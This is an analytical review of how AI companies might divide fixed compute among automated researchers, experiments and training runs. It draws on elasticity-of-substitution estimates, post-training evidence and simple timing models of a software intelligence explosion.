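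$$\gamma K_E^{\rho-1} = (1-\gamma)\,b^{\rho} K_R^{\rho-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{K_R}{K_E} = \left(\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\right)^{\sigma} b^{\sigma-1}.$$

With equal weights, the ratio is simply $b^{\sigma-1}$. It gives automated researchers these shares of the compute that they and experiments have between them:

| Elasticity, $\sigma$ | $b = 1$ | $b = 4$ | $b = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
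| 0 (no substitution) | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 99% |

Better automated researchers should get fewer chips if the elasticity is 0.5, because a small number of chips can already produce more ideas than the rest can test. They should get more chips if the elasticity is 2, because their thinking is now a more efficient use of compute than experiments. AI 2027's compute forecast gives researchers 6% of compute in late 2027, about a sixth of what experiments get, which is consistent with an elasticity below 1.

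Moving chips between researchers and experiments matters most when the two are poor substitutes. At $\sigma = 0.5$, raising $b$ from 1 to 100 multiplies research input by 3.3 if the company moves chips to experiments, but only by 2 if it keeps the split at 50/50. Even infinitely productive researchers couldn't raise research input more than fourfold with the best split, or twofold with the 50/50 split.

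This ceiling is why the elasticity matters so much for a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu work out when progress would keep accelerating if better algorithms made researchers more productive but experiments stayed as expensive as before. In terms of the growth equation's $\lambda$ (how much extra research speeds progress) and $\beta$ (how fast ideas get harder to find), the conditions are:

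| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | $\lambda > \beta$ |
| Exactly 1 | $(1-\gamma)\lambda > \beta$ |
| Below 1 | $\beta < 0$ |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute is above 1, an intelligence explosion requires the usual condition, returns to research greater than 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and the two inputs have equal weights, returns must exceed 2. If it is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find over time, and in that case a fixed staff of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

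### Two estimates from four companies

To estimate $\sigma$, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A company that minimises its costs will use more compute per employee, and the size of that response gives the elasticity:

$$\ln\frac{\text{research compute}}{\text{staff}} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{price of compute}}.$$

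They fitted this to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute, which implies that compute and labour are close substitutes.

Their other version replaces research compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. They measure this as research compute divided by training compute, times a constant for how well small experiments predict large ones. By this measure, experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, because training runs have grown so fast. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that people couldn't replace the experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is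 statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

| Data used | Compute and labour | Frontier experiments and labour |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for confounding | 2.77 | 0.13 |

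Whitfill and Wu describe the results with adjusted compute prices as qualitatively similar, but the adjustment lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1. In an online discussion of their work, one of them derived the same 0.89 by counting better algorithms as a fall in the price of compute. If algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, the price of compute has fallen much further than chip rental prices have, and companies appear to have responded much less strongly to the fall. The estimate for 2020 onwards isn't clearly above 1 either, since its standard error is 0.67.

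The weakest part of the data is research compute, which no company publishes. Whitfill and Wu took each company's training compute from public estimates and assumed that research compute was always a third of it, a ratio based on press reports of OpenAI's 2024 spending. A commenter calculated that this method gives OpenAI about $30 million of research compute for 2023 and 2024, although the company spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. Epoch AI's later estimate of OpenAI's final training runs would put research compute at about nine times training compute. Being wrong by the same factor every year wouldn't bias the baseline estimate, but a ratio that changed over time could.

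The assumption is a bigger problem for the frontier version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments never changes in the data. The regression then only tests whether companies with the same training compute had smaller staffs when labour was relatively expensive. They didn't, so the estimate is near zero. This is weak evidence about whether people can replace experiments, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" because the number of experiments doesn't vary.

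In the baseline estimate, anything else that led companies to build larger models would also look like substitution, because training compute per employee rose steeply over the decade while compute became much cheaper. The staff figures also include people who don't do research, and Whitfill and Wu estimated many wages from job postings and salary websites. In an online version of the work, they said they would choose the frontier estimate if they had to pick one. The paper doesn't choose between the two, which seems wiser given how the frontier estimate arises.

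Both estimates also come from data on human employees, whom the model treats as interchangeable. The division of compute depends on how well AI researchers can replace experiments, but AI researchers may be much faster or more capable than the people in the data.

### How low the ceiling might be

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) presents the case that experiments will limit progress, and replies to it. The argument is that AI research is empirical, so although researchers can plan their experiments better, at some point the chips will be running the best experiments anyone can think of, and extra researchers will add nothing. Ideas also keep getting harder to find, so each new one takes more experiments than the last. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would then slow down.

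Epoch AI made a more precise version of the argument, using an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights and experiment compute held at its current level, the greatest possible speedup from unlimited research labour is $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$:

| Elasticity | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
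| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 102 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |

Published estimates of the elasticity in other parts of the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which implies a maximum speedup of 2 to 100. By the same formula, Whitfill and Wu's adjusted estimate of 0.89 implies a maximum of more than 300. An elasticity slightly below 1 rules out an explosion in the mathematical sense, but the company could still make a great deal of progress before reaching the limit. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would reach the limit almost immediately.

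Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while automated research could raise it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times faster if every employee were as good as the best one instead of the median one.

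Estimates over longer periods also tend to find that inputs substitute for each other more easily. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that businesses need time to invent ways of using a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks that fast automated researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. That may be right, but a company might have to wait for experiments to show whether the new way of working was any good.

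Davidson also replies that a speed limit below 10 is implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. With unlimited expert labour, a company could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of its software. These are good reasons to expect a higher limit than in a washing machine factory, but the figures come from Davidson's own reasoning and his conversations with researchers. He grants that a sceptic could accept a low limit.

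He also argues that a company needs only one route to better AI that isn't limited by compute. It might extrapolate from small experiments, build better tools around existing models, or use AI to produce better training data. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which this wouldn't work. Suppose a system needs two processes, each using half of its compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process needed no compute, the whole system would be only twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most with work whose results take little compute to check, such as making models run faster, and less with the search for better architectures.

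Davidson concludes that the elasticity for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so compute wouldn't seriously limit an intelligence explosion until its late stages. But differences within that range matter earlier than this suggests. If research labour grows a thousandfold, the pace of progress rises about 32-fold at an elasticity of 1 and about 10-fold at 0.83. Both would be dramatic accelerations, but the threefold difference would matter to a company deciding how many chips to move between training and automated research.

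Overall, he estimates a 10% to 40% chance that, despite limited compute, effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

### Cheaper experiments and larger training runs

Davidson's most important reply for the division of compute is that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train a test model of a given ability with half the compute, so it can run twice as many tests. The earlier conditions assumed that only the researchers became more productive.

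If $a$ is the efficiency of experiments, the best ratio with equal weights becomes

$$\frac{K_R}{K_E} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\sigma-1}.$$

If experiments and automated researchers improve at the same rate, the best division of compute between them never changes, whatever the elasticity. Research input grows as fast as the algorithms improve, and progress accelerates whenever $\lambda > \beta$. Compute for experiments would no longer impose a fixed ceiling.

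Researcher efficiency and experiment efficiency probably won't improve at exactly the same rate. Researcher compute runs finished models, while many experiments train new ones, and a technique for running models faster may do little to speed up training. Suppose each doubling of researcher efficiency brings only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a doubling in experiment efficiency. At an elasticity below 1, acceleration requires $\varepsilon\lambda > \beta$. If returns to research are 1.2, experiment efficiency has to improve more than 83% as fast as researcher efficiency. If it doesn't, the explosion fails, and the company should keep moving chips to experiments as its researchers improve.

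Sceptics can answer that the experiments that matter are large. If researchers have to test ideas near the scale of the final model, the compute needed for a test depends on the size of the final training run. For example, if each of a company's training runs uses as much compute as its whole cluster provides in a month, a test at 1% of that scale takes the whole cluster about seven hours. Better algorithms make both the test model and the final model more capable, but the test still takes about seven hours.

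The AI researcher Sholto Douglas said in a podcast interview that changes that help at small scale can hurt at larger scale. Some ideas may not work at all on small models. One commenter in an online discussion doubted that any number of experiments on models as weak as GPT-2 could have produced today's reasoning models, because models that weak couldn't have shown that the methods worked.

Davidson replies that the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. If these experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it hasn't. This is good evidence that near-frontier experiments don't strictly limit progress, but weaker evidence about a future with fixed compute, since the number of researchers also grew over those years and larger training runs may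 have made new kinds of improvement possible.

Some algorithms help only when a company has enough training compute to use them. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T,$$

where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $T$ is training compute. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, better algorithms add nothing until the company trains with more compute. They cite research that found much faster algorithmic progress at large scales than at small ones. But companies may have found such algorithms because they expected to keep scaling up, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for different ones.

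Near-frontier testing would tie the compute needed for each experiment to the size of the training run. A company that halved its training run could run twice as many experiments at the same fraction of the run's size. A larger run would leave fewer chips for experiments and make each one require more compute. One participant in an online discussion suggested that automated researchers could target a training run of about $10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what would otherwise be possible. The participant estimated that this would sacrifice a little over four years of algorithmic progress but allow far more experiments near the new target. Davidson thought the plan plausible. It would make sense if progress at the smaller scale were fast enough to recover the loss and the new algorithms still worked when the company scaled up again.

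### A company with a fifth of its chips running researchers

Estimates from past data say little about a company with millions of automated researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question by comparing three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of compute:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
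| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of researchers | Median at a frontier company | Mixed, after rapid hiring | World's best |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

The 50 years stand for one calendar year in which AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Ryan Greenblatt, the post's main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. He argues that if slowing researchers down and removing most of them hurts that much, speeding them up and adding more should help by a similar factor. He estimates that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

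A company like AutomatedCorp would have 10 million H100s and use a fifth of them, 2 million, to run researchers. Each of the 200,000 fast copies would use 10 chips, and 8 million chips would be left for everything else. Greenblatt assumed the one-fifth share and didn't calculate the best one.

Greenblatt's simple model, described earlier, gives a rough check, with exponents of 0.55 for research labour and 0.45 for research compute. He assumes severe duplication of work at this scale, so 50 times as many researchers count for only about three times as much labour. Multiplied by a 50-fold increase in speed, that gives about 160 times as much effective labour. Using a fifth of the compute for researchers and the rest for experiments slows research by about 10%, which is small compared with the gain from the extra labour. The overall speedup is about 15-fold, before counting the better quality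 of the researchers.

In the same model, the best share for researchers is about 27% if extra chips can only run more copies, because the copies duplicate much of one another's work. If extra chips could make every copy proportionally faster, the best share would be 55%. So a fifth is reasonable under Greenblatt's assumptions, but a company that could use chips to speed up its researchers should probably give them a larger share. These shares depend on an elasticity of 1. With equal weights, a 20-fold speedup on fixed experiment compute would be impossible with an elasticity below about 0.81.

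The symmetry in the argument may not hold. AI companies have built their methods around the labour and compute they have, so losing labour may hurt them more than gaining it helps. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the usual water would ruin the crop but 100 times as much would hardly improve it. He doubts that this matters much for AI research, because research compute has grown more than 10 million-fold since AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model from 2012, without reaching a point where more compute hardly helps.

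Critics of the post had two answers to this. One was that near-frontier experiments didn't grow over that period even though compute did. The other was that the field had years to adapt, while SlowCorp gets 625,000 H100s per researcher without warning and has only a week to use them. A SlowCorp that had always worked under those conditions would have automated more of its testing and made training runs more parallel, so it would do better than the thought experiment suggests. By Greenblatt's reasoning, the speedup at AutomatedCorp would then be smaller too. The guess of 20 is therefore best read as Greenblatt's own expectation, which someone who expects strong bottlenecks has little reason to share.

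### Models with no choice between the two

Tadepalli's October 2026 simulations use compute only to run automated researchers, so they do not model its division between running researchers and training new models. A software intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of the draws, but he warns that this figure is not a probability, because it depends on input ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

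In his model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability (the range of research tasks that AI can do) to improve fast enough. Efficiency is more likely to be the constraint, since it has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. Capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't in 37% of simulations, while the reverse happens in 7%. Better data on efficiency would help most in predicting an explosion, because none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress end in one, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

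Tadepalli's model includes an elasticity of substitution, with a central value of 0.61, and the uncertainty about it hardly affects the results. This elasticity describes how well one research task can replace another. Running experiments isn't an input in the model, so this finding isn't evidence that experiments matter little.

Leaving them out could also raise his estimate of the returns to efficiency. He divides the growth of efficiency, 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, by the growth of research staff, 0.86, and gets 1.07. But the companies' experiment compute also grew. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff count for a third of research input and compute for two thirds, research input grew by about 1.08 a year, and the estimate falls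 to 0.85.

Whether that matters depends on Davidson's point about experiments needing less compute. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the compute needed per researcher, 0.85 is the relevant figure, and progress slows gradually. If experiments keep needing as much compute as they do now, then at an elasticity of 1 only the third of research input that comes from labour feeds back into the loop, and the effective returns are about 0.3. These numbers are rough, especially because the number of chips worldwide may not grow at the same rate as one company's experiment compute, but the assumption about experiments clearly matters more than the gap between 1.07 and 0.85.

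Unlike Tadepalli, Cunningham and colleagues treat training, experiments and running AI researchers as separate uses of compute, but the models in their main text don't determine how to divide a fixed stock among these uses. For their estimates, they assume that companies already divide their research budgets in the best way. If so, 1% more of an input increases research by a percentage equal to that input's share of spending. A company that spends ten times as much on experiments as on running AI researchers would then gain ten times as much research from 1% more experiments as from running 1% more AI researchers. An extra chip-hour would add the same amount of research in either use, as it does at the best ratio above.

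That would let outsiders learn from the companies' own choices if the companies published them. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, which means the share started at 1% or less. If each input's weight in research were fixed, a share that rose as automated researchers became more productive would point to an elasticity above 1. But coding agents had also become able to do tasks that people did before, which increases their weight whatever the elasticity, so the growth is not evidence that thinking can replace experiments.

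Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare what they achieve. Using AI labour instead of human labour would make the experiment cheaper and closer to the choice that a company with automated researchers has to make. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would help very little but doubling both would help a lot, progress is probably limited by experiments.

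## Improving automated researchers without a full training run

A company can improve its automated researchers without training a new model by giving the existing model better instructions or tools, running it with less compute, or training it a little further. The version of Davidson's spreadsheet without retraining treats every software improvement as a change of this kind. If most progress came from such changes, training would hardly compete with research for chips.

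| Improvement | What changes | Compute it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts (the instructions a model receives) | Skill | Researcher compute, if the model writes more before it answers |
| Tools and scaffolding (software that splits up tasks, stores notes and passes work between copies) | Skill and range of tasks | Researcher compute, often many times more per task |
| Cheaper inference | Number of copies, or their speed | Experiment compute during development; afterwards it saves researcher compute |
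| Fine-tuning on selected examples | Skill at particular kinds of work | A little training compute, plus compute for synthetic data |
| More reinforcement learning on the same base model (the network that pretraining produces) | Skill, especially where a computer can check the result | Training compute, in growing amounts |

### The 2023 estimates

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic estimate of how much such changes help. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute $C$ performs as well with the improvement as a model trained with compute $C'$ performs without it, the gain is $C'/C$.

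"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" draws on published results rather than new experiments. One example is Toolformer, a small language model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, learning to use tools therefore helped as much as increasing training compute more than 20-fold. It did not improve Toolformer's translation.

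| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of the original training | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (Toolformer) | Over 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 |
| An agent that searches through possible actions (LATS) | Over 10 | None | 80 |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
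| Training that checker on each step of the reasoning | 8 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | 10 | 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the gains were above 5, and the one-time compute required was typically below 1% of that used in the original training. The fine-tuning in the last row needs a better model as teacher, so it can't improve a company's best model.

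On a fixed cluster, the compute a method needs each time it runs matters more than the compute needed once to set it up. If each automated researcher needs 80 times as much compute, the cluster can run only one-eightieth as many. Suppose the pace of research rises with the number of researchers to the power 0.3, as Forethought guesses, and with effective training compute to the power 0.25, as in the AI Futures Model. A tenfold gain in effective training compute then speeds up research by a factor of 1.8, but having fewer researchers slows it by a factor of 3.7, so using LATS for everything would roughly halve the pace. The better checker, which needs no extra compute to run, would raise the pace by almost 70% if its gain carried over to research. A company would therefore reserve the compute-heavy methods for steps where a better answer is worth many ordinary ones.

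The individual numbers are rough. Most are lower bounds, from tests that the inventors of each technique chose. A value can also be high because larger models hardly do better on that test. The measure doesn't work for many agents, because no amount of training lets a language model without tools run code or browse the web. This is a serious limitation for evaluating automated researchers, since AI research consists largely of such work.

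Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining improvements brings diminishing returns but had too little data to tell. One of their examples supports this suspicion. The developers of AlphaCode, a system that writes programs, added six techniques one after another to a model with a billion parameters. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six lowered the score slightly.

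Many of the 2023 techniques are now standard, so a company can't gain from them again. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that basic tools and prompts add less as models become more capable, while complex agent systems can add more. Letting a model think longer still helps. They cite results in which DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by writing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. But longer thinking did little for earlier models until reinforcement learning taught them to use it. So some of the gain that appears to need no training depends on training a company has already done.

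### Cheaper inference

More efficient inference lets the same compute run more automated researchers, but it doesn't make any of them smarter. It is also hard to tell from the evidence how far efficiency can improve. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. But cheaper hardware explains part of the fall, and newly trained smaller models probably explain much of the rest.

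OpenAI's own figures have the same problem. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Terra model matches the older GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. But Terra is a new model, and OpenAI credits improvements in both the models and the software that runs them. A company that kept its old model would get only the software improvements.

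Chan and colleagues note that existing estimates of the returns to AI research measure how efficiently companies train models, and that nobody knows whether research into running models brings similar returns. If research into running models has lower returns, the improvements that can be deployed soonest would also run out first.

### Eighteen months on one base model

OpenAI's models are the best evidence that a company can improve its models substantially without new pretraining. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o's base model, and that post-training alone drove the gains in OpenAI's models for 18 months. These claims come from SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, and not from OpenAI. Kourabi and Patel also write that OpenAI had problems with pretraining at the time, and that Google, Anthropic and xAI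 gained significantly from doing more of it. OpenAI may have kept its old base model partly because it had no better one.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the methods behind reasoning models, which arrived around September 2024, let a company reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. Before then, most language models took about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In the paper's example, pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million. The estimate rests on limited data, and the saving varies between benchmarks.

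OpenAI's final training runs became cheaper, but Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on research and development compute nearly doubled in 2025, to about $9 billion. New post-training methods need a lot of testing, which costs more on larger models. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model than GPT-4.5. So a company may use part of the compute it saves on training to run more experiments.

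### When post-training becomes the expensive part

Post-training was cheap because it started from almost nothing. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that companies could increase the compute for reasoning methods tenfold every four months. If pretraining stays at 100 units, the increases look like this:

| Post-training compute | Total training compute | Post-training's share | Cost of the latest tenfold increase |
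|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1% | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% | 9% more compute |
| 100 | 200 | 50% | 82% more compute |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 91% | 450% more compute |

The first increase adds little to the total training budget, but the third makes it more than five times as large. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that growth at this rate couldn't last much more than another year.

Companies seem to differ widely in how much compute they spend on post-training relative to pretraining. Kourabi and Patel put post-training at about 5% of pretraining compute for Alibaba's Qwen models, and probably below 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, used more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model, according to a secondhand account in Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). No comparable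 figure is public for OpenAI's or Anthropic's newest models. Outside estimates of final training runs, such as Denain and Wu's for OpenAI's 2024 models, already include post-training, so moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning doesn't lower the share of a company's compute that counts as training.

Reinforcement learning also competes with automated researchers for chips, and more directly than pretraining does. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides reinforcement learning compute among generating attempts, judging them and updating the model. Chips designed for inference suit the first two, so a company that holds such chips for its automated researchers could use them for reinforcement learning much more easily than for pretraining.

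The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as moderately compute-intensive but highly labour-intensive. Much of the labour goes into building environments, the simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and a program grades the results. Kourabi and Patel describe a public project that started with 450,000 code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share software. A language model worked out how to install and test each piece of software, and automatic checks left 21,336 usable tasks, fewer than one in 20. Automated researchers could do more of this work, but this would use researcher compute.

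The resulting skills may not carry over to the rest of AI research either. Forethought considers generalisation from reinforcement learning still fairly limited. If it stays limited, a company may have to build environments for most parts of its research before its models can do all of it.

### What an old base model can't use

In AI 2027's compute forecast, the company post-trains one model for most of a year. It is unclear whether the gains would last that long. OpenAI's 18 months suggest a lot of improvement is possible, but humans did most of that research. Automated researchers working ten times as fast would exhaust the same gains in less than two months.

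Two recent papers suggest that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can add. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied models with 20 million to 680 million parameters, varying the amount of pretraining before reinforcement learning. When the total compute budget was small, it was best to spend most of it on pretraining, because more reinforcement learning didn't make up for too little pretraining. The best share for reinforcement learning rose as the budget grew.

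In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pretraining gets the largest share of compute, and the best share for reinforcement learning first rises and then falls as the budget grows. The two papers disagree about large budgets, and neither includes tests near the scale of a frontier model. Both imply that reinforcement learning improves a model more when the model is better pretrained. A company that delays new pretraining would then get smaller and smaller gains from reinforcement learning.

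While a company keeps its base model, its discoveries about pretraining go unused. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months, which is four doublings, or a factor of 16, in 18 months. If half of those doublings came from pretraining methods, a company that kept its base model for 18 months would have a fourfold efficiency gain to apply to the next one. At the start of Davidson's spreadsheets, algorithms double in efficiency about once a month, so the same gain would accumulate in four months. Some methods can be applied to an existing base model through further pretraining, but that also takes training compute.

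An old model's knowledge of its field also goes out of date. Forethought points out that today's models know the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, from millions of tutorials, posts and pieces of code. If automated researchers invent a replacement, no such material will exist for it. Training a model on the researchers' own papers would help it less than reading them would help a human student, because models need many more examples to learn something new. The company could have its AI generate the examples, but this would use more compute. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax" and expects it to slow progress but not stop it. Part of the tax applies even if the company never changes its base model, since its automated researchers have to understand the new methods to build on them.

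### Twice the researchers or a better model

A made-up example shows how the two kinds of improvement compare. All of its figures are illustrative. A company uses its whole cluster for research, and can do either or both of these things:

- Adopt a cheaper way of running its model, which doubles the number of researchers on the same chips from the first day.
- Train a new model on half the cluster for 60 days, after which research goes 1.5 times as fast.

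Assume, as Forethought's guesses imply, that doubling the researchers alone makes research 1.23 times as fast, and that halving all research compute slows it to 0.66 of its normal pace. Ignore the growing difficulty of ideas. The table measures progress in days of research at the original pace:

| Choice | Progress by day 60 | Progress by day 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 180 |
| Cheaper inference | 74 | 222 |
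| New model | 40 | 220 |
| Both | 49 | 270 |

More efficient inference stays ahead of training a new model for the first six months, and it carries no risk of a failed run. But training the new model is just as worthwhile with it as without it. Without more efficient inference, the company loses 20 days of research to the training run and recovers them by about day 101. The loss rises to 25 days with it, because the displaced chips could have supported twice as many researchers. The new model's advantage grows by the same proportion, so the company still breaks even on day 101. If the more efficient method didn't work on the new model, the company wouldn't break even until about day 153.

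The company could also keep the same number of researchers and use the freed chips for training. If researchers used a fifth of the cluster, as in Greenblatt's imaginary AutomatedCorp, this would free a tenth of the cluster. The training run would then not displace any research, but it would take 300 days instead of 60. If researchers used 6%, as in AI 2027's forecast, it would take 1,000 days.

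## When to pause research, train alongside it, or wait

A company with a fixed cluster can stop all research until its next training run ends, train on some of the chips while research continues on the others, or delay the run and keep working with the old model. Nobody appears to have published a model that compares all three options. Davidson assumes a permanent even split between training and research. *GATE* assumes that training goes on continuously, so the planner never has to decide when to start a run. *GATE* justifies this partly on the grounds that modern training has many stages, and that companies can use checkpoints (saved copies of an unfinished model) while training continues.

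*The Challenger* (2025) studies a similar problem in ordinary machine learning, namely when new data justify replacing a working model with a newly trained one. With perfect foresight, it is typically best to train only the replacement that will go into use, because training any other would be wasted. Automated researchers are different, because even a model that the company soon replaces can speed up the research behind its successor.

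### Training towards a deadline

The closest published model concerns the length of a run. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting early leaves more time to train, and starting late gives access to better chips and algorithms. If these improve at a rate $g$, a run that starts $L$ before the deadline has effective compute proportional to

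$$L\,e^{-gL}, \qquad \text{which is largest at } L = \frac{1}{g}.$$

Training runs have a maximum useful length, because a run beyond that limit would achieve less than one that started later with better algorithms and hardware. Epoch AI's updated estimate of the limit is 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months, assuming that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware improves 1.35-fold. With a fixed stock of chips, only the algorithms improve, and the limit rises to almost 11 months.

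If algorithms double in efficiency every month, as they do at the start of Davidson's spreadsheets, the limit is 43 days. At that rate, it would be a mistake for a company to repeat the original 100-day run from scratch, because it could instead do research for 57 days, train for 43, and have a model with 1.6 times as much effective compute on the same date.

The formula gives the switching date for the deadline plan that a member of the AI Futures team described, but only if the company cares only about the model it has on the last day. A company whose AI does its research also needs to count the research completed before then. The formula also describes real developers poorly. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* finds that the lengths of past runs fit all but the shortest of the proposed limits, but that the data don't support the formula's underlying model of how developers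 choose.

### A 120-day comparison

The figures in this example are invented. A company has 120 days. Training a new model would take 30 days on its whole cluster. Research on the whole cluster produces one software doubling every 30 days, and the new model would make research $m$ times as fast. Suppose at first that the speed of research is proportional to the compute it gets.

- If the company never retrains, it gets 4 doublings.
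- If it pauses research, it trains for 30 days and does faster research for 90, which gives $3m$ doublings.
- If it trains on half the cluster, the run takes 60 days, during which the other half produces one doubling. The last 60 days add $2m$, for a total of $1+2m$.

Pausing beats the half split whenever $m$ is above 1, because both use 30 days of the cluster's time but pausing delivers the new model a month earlier. Pausing beats waiting when $m$ is above 1.33. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of about 9% per capability-index point, so the new model would have to score a little over three points higher to reach that threshold.

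The half split does better if researchers duplicate one another's work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI companies under regulation, represents this duplication by having research speed rise with the square root of research compute. Half the cluster then does 71% as much research as all of it, and the half split gives $1.41+2m$ doublings. It is the best of the three choices when $m$ is between about 1.29 and 1.41. Waiting is best below that range, and pausing is best above it.

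A company doesn't have to choose between half and all. If it gives a fraction $f$ of the cluster to training, the total under the square-root rule is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-f}}{f} + \left(4-\frac{1}{f}\right)m.$$

| Choice | $m=1.2$ | $m=1.35$ | $m=1.5$ | $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Pause research | 3.60 | 4.05 | 4.50 | 6.00 |
| Half split, research proportional to compute | 3.40 | 3.70 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
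| Half split, square-root rule | 3.81 | 4.11 | 4.41 | 5.41 |
| 80% to training, square-root rule | 3.86 | 4.27 | 4.68 | 6.06 |

Leaving a fifth of the chips on research works well because research continues at 45% of its normal pace, while the training run takes only 37.5 days instead of 30. If the company can choose any split, retraining beats waiting once $m$ passes 1.25. The best share for training is 75% at that point, 85% at $m=1.5$ and 93% at $m=2$. An even split is therefore never best, and the company should either give training at least 75% of the chips or not train at all.

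The example doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. Including this effect would lower all the totals but leave their order unchanged, because the plan that does the most research would still end up with the best algorithms.

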